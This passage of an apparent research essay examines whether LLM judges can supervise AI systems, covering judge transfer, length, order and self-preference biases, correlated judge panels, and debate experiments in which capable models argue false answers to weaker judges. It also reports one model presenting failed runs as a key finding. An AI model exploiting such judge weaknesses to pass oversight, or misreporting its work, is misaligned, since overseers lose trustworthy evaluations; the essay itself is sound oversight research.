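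To check whether the judge had only learned to recognize a style, the experimenters had it score reworded versions of the test critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model. On Mandarin translations, however, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions. Longer training may fix this. In the one division where the experimenters extended training from three passes through the data to twelve, the ranking error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

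These tests show that the judge doesn't depend on particular wording. They don't measure transfer to a new task, because a reworded critique makes the same point about the same position and keeps the same expert rating. Testing transfer would require running the trained judge on texts of another kind.

### Leaving one argumentation task out

*ArgBench* trained eight open-weight models on all its tasks except one, then tested them on the missing task. For comparison, it also trained the same models directly on that task. It did this for five tasks, one of which was rating an argument as low, medium or high in quality. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

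| Model | Trained on argument rating | Trained on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.512 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.513 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.377 | 0.419 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.542 | 0.518 |
| Mistral-22B | 0.554 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.381 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.388 | 0.280 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.562 | 0.477 |

Four of the eight models scored higher when trained only on other tasks than when trained directly on this one, and the averages are almost equal, at 0.479 with direct training and 0.469 without. These results are weaker evidence for transfer than they appear, because the other tasks included several similar ones, such as choosing the better of two arguments and rating arguments on a six-level scale. Without scores for the same eight models before training, the comparison also can't show how much either kind of training helped. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 without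 any of this training, which is higher than three of the eight directly trained models.

Spotting personal attacks in an argument also transferred well, with seven of the eight models losing less than 0.06. Other tasks transferred less well. For example, every model scored between 0.03 and 0.28 lower at judging how similar two arguments were when that task was left out of the training.

A further experiment with Mistral-22B tested which skills transfer by training the model on all the tasks for one skill, then on argument rating itself. Training on argument rating alone gave a score of 0.554. Training first on other quality tasks gave 0.540, and training first on finding arguments gave 0.552. If judging quality were a general skill, the other quality tasks should have been the best preparation. No preparatory training improved on direct training for the other four tasks either.

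### Research ideas and counseling sessions

The broadest evidence of transfer comes from AI judges of research papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and the models received only titles, abstracts and dates. Citation counts provided 720,341 training pairs, a scale that human ratings can't match.

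To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained some judges only on computer science. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the models got right in other fields.

| Model and field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 79.9 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, physics | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, other fields | 63.9 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
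| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 73.5 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, physics | 60.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, other fields | 60.1 | 78.9 | 78.4 |

If training on all fields is used as a proxy for direct training, between a third and just over half of the benefit transferred with Qwen3-30B, and nearly all of it with Qwen2.5-32B. It isn't clear why the two models differ so much.

Some of the gains may have little to do with judging. The models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, but the smallest model scored 5% before training, so it must usually have given inconsistent or unusable answers. Learning to choose the same paper in both orders helps in every field. The extra row for unrelated training would measure this effect.

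The citation judges also improved at predicting other measures of success. Training on citations raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy at predicting which of two papers got better peer-review scores from 77% to 88%, and its accuracy at predicting which got more online attention from 78% to 86%. Because prestige and fashionable topics could influence citations, review scores and online attention, Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs with similar topics. The gains were still 8 to 12 points, so prestige and topic can't explain all of the improvement. It remains unclear whether the judges recognize good ideas or some other feature of popular papers.

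In one study of counseling, training on other material seemed to work better than training on the same kind of material. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used three collections of simulated conversations. In two, medical students talked to patients about tick bites or to parents about vaccination. In the third, trainee teachers talked to parents. Four small language models scored each transcript on qualities such as active listening. Hallmen and André then trained a regression to predict an expert's overall rating from these scores and nonverbal measures such as pitch and smiling. The average rank correlation between the predictions and the expert ratings was 0.53 when the regression was trained on the other two collections and 0.42 when it was trained on sessions from the same collection.

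Part of this advantage comes from having more data. The other two collections supplied 110 to 142 training sessions, compared with 42 to 68 from a single collection. With equal numbers of sessions, the figure for the other collections falls from 0.53 to 0.51. The gap also depends on how the correlations are calculated. When Hallmen and André scored both versions on the same small groups of sessions, it shrank from 0.113 to 0.065, and without the nonverbal measures it was only 0.006. For the language models' scores, training on the other collections was therefore about as useful as training on the same collection.

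The choice of training collection also made little difference to the regression. Its predictions for the teachers had a correlation of 0.63 after training on tick-bite consultations and 0.61 after training on vaccination talks. However, the study did not train the language models themselves, so only the regression's weights for combining their scores transferred.

The system's ranking of sessions transferred better than its absolute scores. Its average prediction was 3.28 for sessions that experts rated 2 and 3.94 for those they rated 5, so the QWK was only 0.33. Hallmen and André recommend using the system to decide which sessions a teacher should look at first, not to give marks.

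### Newer models and unseen questions

A judge that supervises AI systems has to stay accurate as those systems improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. They trained three models with each of three methods to produce nine judges. After training on solutions by older, weaker models, all nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on solutions by newer, stronger ones.

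The newer solutions don't seem to have been inherently harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues trained the nine judges on newer solutions, eight were more accurate on those than on the older ones. All nine also judged the newer solutions more accurately than they had after training on the older ones, by up to 7.6 points. The judges had apparently learned something specific to the models whose solutions they trained on. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer solutions removed much of the problem.

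Singh and colleagues also compared judges' accuracy on new solutions to problems from the training set with their accuracy on new solutions to other problems. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on the unseen problems, by as much as 10.2 points, so a test on familiar problems overstates how well a judge does on new ones. Part of the gap may come from judges remembering the answers to problems they trained on. Training may still have helped with new problems, since this comparison doesn't include an untrained judge.

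Dev and colleagues also tested two Prometheus models, which are trained specifically to evaluate text. The Prometheus models' errors were 0.286 on essays and 0.346 on HarmBench, more than twice those of any general-purpose model with the same rubric. This shows that specialist training can't always make up for a lack of general ability, but it isn't a fair test of such training, because Prometheus builds on much weaker language models.

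### Why some judges transfer and others don't

A change of subject doesn't by itself prevent transfer. Training on computer science helped with physics, and training on medical consultations helped with conversations between teachers and parents. Transfer seems to depend more on whether the same features distinguish good work in both tasks. A good counselor listens and paraphrases whether the topic is ticks or school reports, and the experts' rating forms for doctors and teachers cover many of the same techniques. But an error in one mathematical solution may have nothing in common with an error in the next, so the judge has to work through each problem. Newer models may also make different errors from older ones. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them set out to test it.

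A judge trained on essay scores could learn lessons that don't apply to other tasks. For example, the human scores in ASAP 2.0 rise steeply with length, so a judge could learn from them that longer is better. That would help it grade other student essays but make it worse at judging proofs or research plans, where a short answer may be the best one.

Premise 3 therefore has some support for transfer between closely related tasks, but almost none for transfer from essays or speeches to the work that oversight is meant to cover. Part of the missing table would be easy to fill in, because thousands of scored essays, IBM's 631 rated speeches and the judge trained on LMCA already exist. Running the judge on the essays and speeches before and after its training would show whether learning to judge philosophical arguments helps with either. In the meantime, a developer who needs a judge of research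 plans would do better to have experts rate a few hundred plans than to rely on how well the judge scores essays.

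## Whether judges respond to quality or to features that accompany it

A judge's skill might not transfer if it consists of responding to features that accompany quality. Length, a wide vocabulary and a tidy layout usually go with good work, so a judge that responds only to them can still agree closely with human raters. Premise 4 is that the agreement comes from assessing quality itself.

### What makes a score valid

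Researchers in educational testing have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1989, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test. He described two ways such a conclusion can go wrong. The score can leave out part of the quality it should measure, as when an essay scorer ignores whether the evidence supports the claim, or it can vary with something irrelevant, such as handwriting.

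The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing down every step between a performance and the decision based on it, then testing the weakest steps. For an essay exam, the rater has to apply the rubric properly, the student has to get a similar score from other raters and on other assignments, and the score has to reflect how well the student writes outside the exam. Agreement with human raters is mainly evidence about whether the rubric was applied properly.

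A small example shows why. Judge C reads for quality, while Judge D gives one point per hundred words.

| Text | Words | Human score | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essay 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Student essay 2 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Student essay 3 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Student essay 4 | 500 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New text 1 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| New text 2 | 400 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| New text 3 | 300 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
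| New text 4 | 200 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Both judges have a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 on the student essays, so no agreement statistic can distinguish them there. The writers of the new texts pad weak arguments and state good ones briefly. On these texts, Judge C's QWK is still 1, but Judge D's falls to −1. With a pass mark of 4, Judge D accepts the two worst texts and rejects the two best.

Real judges fall somewhere between C and D, but it is hard to tell where from student essays, because essay length alone can predict human scores fairly well. On ASAP 2.0, word count alone reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.69.

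### Nonsense essays

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and students at MIT and Harvard wrote a program that generates essays with the features that usually accompany good writing but no quality. The program, called the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), takes up to three keywords and produces long, grammatical sentences that are full of rare words but mean nothing. MY Access!, a commercial scoring product, gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 points out of 6. BABEL essays also got high marks from e-rater, the scorer that ETS uses alongside human raters on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school.

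ETS replied that a person also reads every GRE essay and would catch nonsense. One of its researchers argued that a student who could supply every feature the program measures would be writing well. In 2018, other ETS researchers published a method for flagging essays generated by BABEL.

The human reader is a real safeguard, but relying on one means admitting that the program's score isn't valid on its own. Perelman's own example contradicts the argument about students, since BABEL produces the features without writing well. The detector solves a narrower problem than the one Perelman raised, because it recognizes the output of one generator and a different generator might need a different detector.

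BABEL's essays would probably not get high scores from a current language model. E-rater combined measurements such as word length and sentence structure, while a language model processes each word in the context of the words around it, so it will likely detect that the sentences don't fit together. A more relevant test for such a judge is text whose individual sentences make sense but whose argument is bad.

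Carlos Fenollosa compared a model's scores for student project reports with his own and found that the model gave very high marks to elegant reports, apparently written with ChatGPT, that were poorly reasoned and full of errors. This is one grader's experience, and a grader who suspects that a student used ChatGPT may mark the report too harshly. But it fits the LMCA experiment, in which an untrained judge overrated worthless critiques by models more often than those by people.

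### Order of presentation

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two texts is unrelated to their quality, so any effect of order on the judgment is an error. This effect is also the easiest distortion to measure, since a researcher only has to swap the texts and ask again.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether four small open-weight judges (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) changed their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. They used 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which labels the correct answer, and 1,802 pairs of replies to MT-Bench's conversational questions. Swapping the order changed 32% to 50% of the verdicts on JudgeBench and 17% to 38% on MT-Bench. Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because repeating the comparison in the same order on 100 JudgeBench pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed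 between 19 and 47.

A judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on those pairs. If a judge flips on a share f of pairs and is right on a share a of the rest, its overall accuracy is

(1 − f)a + f/2

A judge that flips on 40% of pairs and is right on 65% of the others has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 59%, because each flipped pair counts as half right. These figures are typical of the experiment, where the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs on which they didn't flip.

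Shaik and colleagues also found that a simple formula applied to a judge's activations, recorded just before the verdict, can partly predict a flip. It worked best for Qwen3-8B, giving a pair that would flip a higher risk estimate than a pair that wouldn't about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about the same on MT-Bench, although the formula had been fitted only on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure on JudgeBench was only 62%. A developer with access to the activations could use such a formula to pick out verdicts that need a second look, but it doesn't show what causes the flips.

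Larger judges do better, but not when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version of the test, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

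| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

These rates also include cases where a judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, and some random variation. The hard pairs matter more for oversight because a developer who trains a model or picks the best of its answers compares texts by the same author.

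Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

Consistency is necessary for validity but doesn't establish it, because a judge can apply the wrong standard consistently. Feng and colleagues present their measures of consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. Across the 13 models, inconsistency has a rank correlation of 0.80 with errors on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer is the more attractive one. But Judge D, which counts words, would show neither kind of inconsistency they measure. It would never change its verdict when someone swapped two texts, and it would never prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

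### Length and style

Researchers can test whether a judge has the wrong standard by rewriting an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, did this with five features of presentation. The average reversal rate across the five was 28.6%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length reversed it in 36.6% in a separate test.

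How serious this is depends on what the rewriting changed. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list may add new points, and a judge could then be right to prefer it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be less easily swayed. Even so, added content alone is unlikely to explain reversals in more than a third of cases.

A judge can have good reason to consider length. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one-word answers to judge, such as "yes" or "agree", and it scored them very low. That is reasonable, because a one-word answer contains no argument to assess. Length becomes a problem when extra words add nothing but still raise the score.

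On ASAP 2.0, human scores correlated with essay length much more strongly than the models' scores did. Making a judge less sensitive to length may therefore improve its verdicts on chatbot answers but reduce its agreement with human scores on student essays.

### The judge's own work and opinions

Model judges often prefer text written by models, including themselves. Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested this with descriptions of 109 products and abstracts of 100 scientific papers, according to a summary in *AI Research Briefs*. GPT-4 chose the model-written product description over the human one 87% to 88% of the time and the model-written abstract 77% of the time.

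These percentages don't establish a bias, since the model-written versions may have been better. Comparisons in which the human work is known to be better would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's everyday work would supply material for such a test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from that work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

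An earlier round of the same project suggests why a model might overrate its own work on such tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1, after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A model that misses such flaws while producing its work may also miss them when judging it.

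A judge can also favour its own work without having a particular preference for its own writing. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that a judge may implicitly answer the question itself and compare its answer with the one it is judging. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answers, so they also tend to approve of each other's.

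If a model answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and would give the same answers again when judging, it will approve all of its own answers, including the 30% that are wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will agree with the model on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the questions, so the model will score the expert below itself even though the expert is more accurate.

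*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to each question, then used it as a reference when choosing between a correct and an incorrect response. Its agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Much of the lost agreement returned when a person wrote the reference, so the difficulty of grading those questions doesn't fully explain the low figure.

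Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. If shared answers were the whole explanation, self-preference should shrink as models improve, because two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions, which leaves little room for favouritism. Either the models also respond to something else, such as a familiar style, or shared tastes matter more than shared answers. Many writing tasks have no correct answer for the models to converge on.

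A judge's views on the subject can also affect its verdict. Radharapu and colleagues collected about 900 divisive questions, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. Five models mostly called these questions debatable when answering them directly. When they judged an argument for each side, they picked a winner far more often, even though the prompt allowed a tie. When two models debated a question, the judge tended to keep its initial view regardless of which models were debating. A judge can legitimately prefer an argument because it is better, but one that keeps its initial view across different debaters is probably scoring the position as well as the argument.

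### When model-written work really is better

Some preferences for model writing are correct, and human judges can help to show this. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good. In blind comparisons, an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI-written reviews in a large majority of cases (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

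The editors' verdict makes self-preference an unlikely explanation for the AI judge's choices here. Nobody has made the same check on the GPT-4.1 speeches that model judges put above those of expert debaters. Even for the peer reviews, the editors' verdict doesn't fully settle whether the AI judge responded to quality, since editors may also overvalue thoroughness and a constructive tone. Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another on 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

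### Differences between groups of writers

When a judge responds to an irrelevant feature that is more common in one group of writers, its scores become unfair to that group. For example, people writing essays in a second language may leave out articles or choose unusual prepositions while making a strong argument. A judge that gives these slips too much weight will underrate these writers as a group.

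GPT-4o can to some extent infer from an essay alone whether the student who wrote it is a native speaker of English. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers are larger when it identifies them correctly.

The essays that GPT-4o recognizes as non-native are likely to be the ones with the most visible second-language features. The judge may be penalizing those features, whoever the writer is, so the recognition itself may not cause the errors. To test this, a sentence about the writer's background could be added to the prompt, true for half the essays and false for the rest. If the scores change with the stated background, the judge is responding to the group. If they don't, the way the rubric treats grammar should be changed. Llama 3.1 70B's harsh grammar scores for English learners look more like the second case.

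Overall agreement figures can hide unfairness. If one writer in ten is a non-native speaker, and a judge scores those writers one point too low and everyone else without error, its average error is only 0.1 points. To detect this bias, a school has to compare the judge's scores for native and non-native speakers whose essays human raters scored equally. This comparison assumes that the human raters treated both groups alike.

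### Why six judges can count for little more than one

Some developers use several model judges and trust verdicts on which they agree. That makes sense if their errors are independent. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then averaging k judges reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Six judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3 independent judges, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are equivalent to only 1.2. Adding more judges at that higher correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.25.

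In the debating competition that Miyaguchi and Johnston analysed, the scores of any two of the six model judges had a correlation of roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on every criterion except clarity. Some of this correlation may reflect a shared response to real quality, so the judges' errors may be less correlated than their scores. But where the judges agreed, they did not reliably match the annotators' labels, which suggests that shared error accounted for a substantial part of their agreement.

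Miyaguchi and Johnston then estimated each judge's accuracy without human labels, using a statistical model that treats a judge as accurate if it tends to agree with the rest. On whether replies were well supported, the estimated accuracy averaged 0.69, while the judges' F1 against the official labels averaged only 0.24. These measures aren't on the same scale, so comparing how they rank the judges is a better check. The judges' ranking by estimated accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22) with their ranking on the official labels. The correlation rose to 0.29 when the model accounted for which judges were related.

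Another team's weaker judges, all based on Llama 8B, correlated at only 0.17 to 0.27 with the six leading models. Low correlation makes a judge more useful in a panel only if its scores differ because they add information, not because they are noisy, and these judges also agreed poorly with one another.

Miyaguchi and Johnston attribute the agreement within model families to shared training data. This is plausible, since companies reuse data between their models and all of them draw heavily on the public web. But it is an inference, because the experiment didn't measure what the models had trained on, and similar training methods could have the same effect. In either case, if all six models learned in training to favor confident, well-organized prose, they will agree in favoring a well-organized reply even when the evidence doesn't support it.

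Feng and colleagues also found that panels helped only slightly. A panel of three strong models had an inconsistency of 24.5% on hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member.

### Human raters have biases too

Defenders of model judges reply that people are no better, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, human verdicts on hard pairs changed with the order 33% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But different people judged the two orders, so some of the changes must be ordinary disagreement, which inflates the human figure.

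Halo is the tendency of a good overall impression to raise every trait score. A first comparison, between different exams, suggested that model judges showed as much halo as trained raters or more. Sunkavalli made a fairer comparison by having models and people score the same essays, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Asking a model to score each trait in a separate call also halved its halo, though doing this with people would be expensive.

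The reply that people are biased too is strong when a model judge would take over work that people now do. A school choosing between teachers and a model only needs to know which is less biased. But the reply doesn't support premise 4. If the raters and the judge both give too much credit for length, they agree partly because they make the same mistake, so evidence of human bias makes their agreement weaker evidence.

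A student graded by several teachers over the years also meets different biases, which partly average out. One teacher may be hard on slang and another on untidy structure. A school that uses one model applies the same bias to every essay, so a student whose style the model undervalues loses marks each time. Choosing a model is also riskier than choosing a trained rater. After adjusting for how widely each rater spreads scores, Sunkavalli found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among trained raters. A fixed bias is also easier to exploit, which matters most when another model trains against the judge.

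### Tests that separate quality from its companions

In ordinary collections of texts, quality and polish rise together, so researchers have to make texts in which they don't. The basic design takes a sound argument and a flawed one, and writes each in a polished and a plain version. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 10:

| | Sound argument | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 8 | 7 |
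| Plain | 5 | 4 |

This judge adds three points for polish and only one for soundness. Ordinary texts would have hidden this if their sound arguments were mostly polished and their flawed ones mostly plain. A researcher would see mostly 8s and 4s and attribute the whole four-point gap to soundness.

Controlled rewrites fill in the columns of such a table. It is hard to change only the style, particularly when a model does the rewriting, so people should check that the meaning is unchanged. The experiment should also include neutral rewordings that change neither polish nor content. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts after a neutral rewording, only reversals beyond that rate are evidence of a bias towards style.

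Researchers can plant flaws in an answer to test whether a judge responds to its content or its style. They can reverse a step in the reasoning, change a figure or attach evidence that supports a different claim, while keeping the wording and length almost the same. Krumdick and colleagues similarly edited the correct reference answers they gave to their judges, keeping the style but making the conclusion wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A judge that responded only to style would have done equally well with correct and wrong references, so these judges were clearly using the content, at least when they had something to compare it with. Planted flaws need to vary in difficulty, because a judge that notices a wrong total may still miss a gap in an argument.

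Matching length is simpler. Radharapu and colleagues limited both arguments to 100 words and alternated which side came first. Researchers commonly collect texts of any length instead and adjust for length statistically. This can also remove some real differences in quality, because longer essays often have more substance. Setting a limit before writing avoids this problem but disadvantages writers who need room for a complicated argument.

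Such tests would also help with the peer reviews, where editors and an AI judge agree but might both be responding to thoroughness. King and Worthington's comparison could be repeated on papers with planted errors. Counting the errors each review catches would show whether the AI-written reviews are better at finding mistakes or only more pleasant to read.

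## Judging which side of a debate is right

Premise 5 is that a judge can tell which answer is right even when a more capable model argues for the wrong one. Skill at rating speeches doesn't guarantee this, because a good speaker can make a strong case for a false claim.

Whether the truth is easier to argue for seems to depend on who is arguing and who is listening. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people and language models tried to talk participants out of their answers to a question. Models persuaded unsure participants of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only when a participant was already confident of the right answer. In the experiment that compared human persuaders with models, the humans were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but the models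 were not. In AI oversight, the judge is unsure and the speaker is a model, so both conditions are unfavourable. But these participants heard only one side, whereas a debate adds an opponent.

### One question, two procedures

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, one true and one false in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained the existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up after concluding that such flights were not viable. A debate on this pair goes as follows:

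1. The judge picks the statement that seems right and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 get one statement each to defend. They write up to 100 words at the same time, so neither sees the other's opening. One points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that a ban in 1973 kept it off profitable routes across America. The other argues that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".
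3. Each debater reads what the other wrote and replies. They do this twice.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange, picks a statement again and gives a new confidence.

The line about banning something that doesn't exist follows logically from a false premise, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde might well accept it. The debate at least gives that judge a name and a date to weigh against it.

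In a consultancy on the same pair, one copy of the model defends its assigned statement over three rounds while the judge asks questions. If that statement is false, Concorde probably won't come up unless the judge thinks to ask about it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured how often consultants mislead people. They had 68 participants judge claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as the consultant or as both debaters. When the consultant argued for the truth, judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions. When it argued for a falsehood, judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer less often, but still in 51% of sessions. Over all sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate.

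### When the judge cannot see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the result that did most to revive interest in debate. It used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it appeared in the story. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words, so a debate gave the judge no more text than a consultancy.

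| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge. Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since future models will presumably be more persuasive.

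This experiment relies heavily on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. The only thing the judges lacked was information, whereas a person who supervises a very capable model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three of them, only the debaters could see a source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. Letting the judge read the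 text worked better than debate.

When judges could see the same information as the debaters, the benefit of debate over answering alone mostly disappeared. On the text-only questions in this setting, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debates and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with a debate than without one. A judge may therefore need to be weaker than the debaters to learn anything from them, but strong enough to follow what they write.

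Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about equally likely to accept this answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent disputed the answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

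### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues went further and let every participant take its own view. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic from the same model decides whether to agree with it. Both give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge, which has seen the problem and the solution, labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it considers false, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in the earlier experiments.

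The problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of programming competition problems with automated tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check answers to both, which made it possible to check whether each verdict was right.

The main measure was macro-F1. For one label, such as "correct",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

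where TP is the number of solutions that rightly got the label, FP the number that wrongly got it, and FN the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. If it also caught half of the wrong solutions, without rejecting any right ones, its macro-F1 would be 0.76. The measure suits this experiment because a judge that hears only from the proposer tends to approve too much.

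The table gives the five pairings, with the share of problems each model solved alone in brackets. The changes come from unrounded scores.

| Problems | Debater | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
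| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small changes are not. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better under consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate, which puts the significant gains at about 7 to 16 points.

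The judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely changed. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't have this effect, so the benefit there doesn't come just from using more computing power.

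### What the critic has to add

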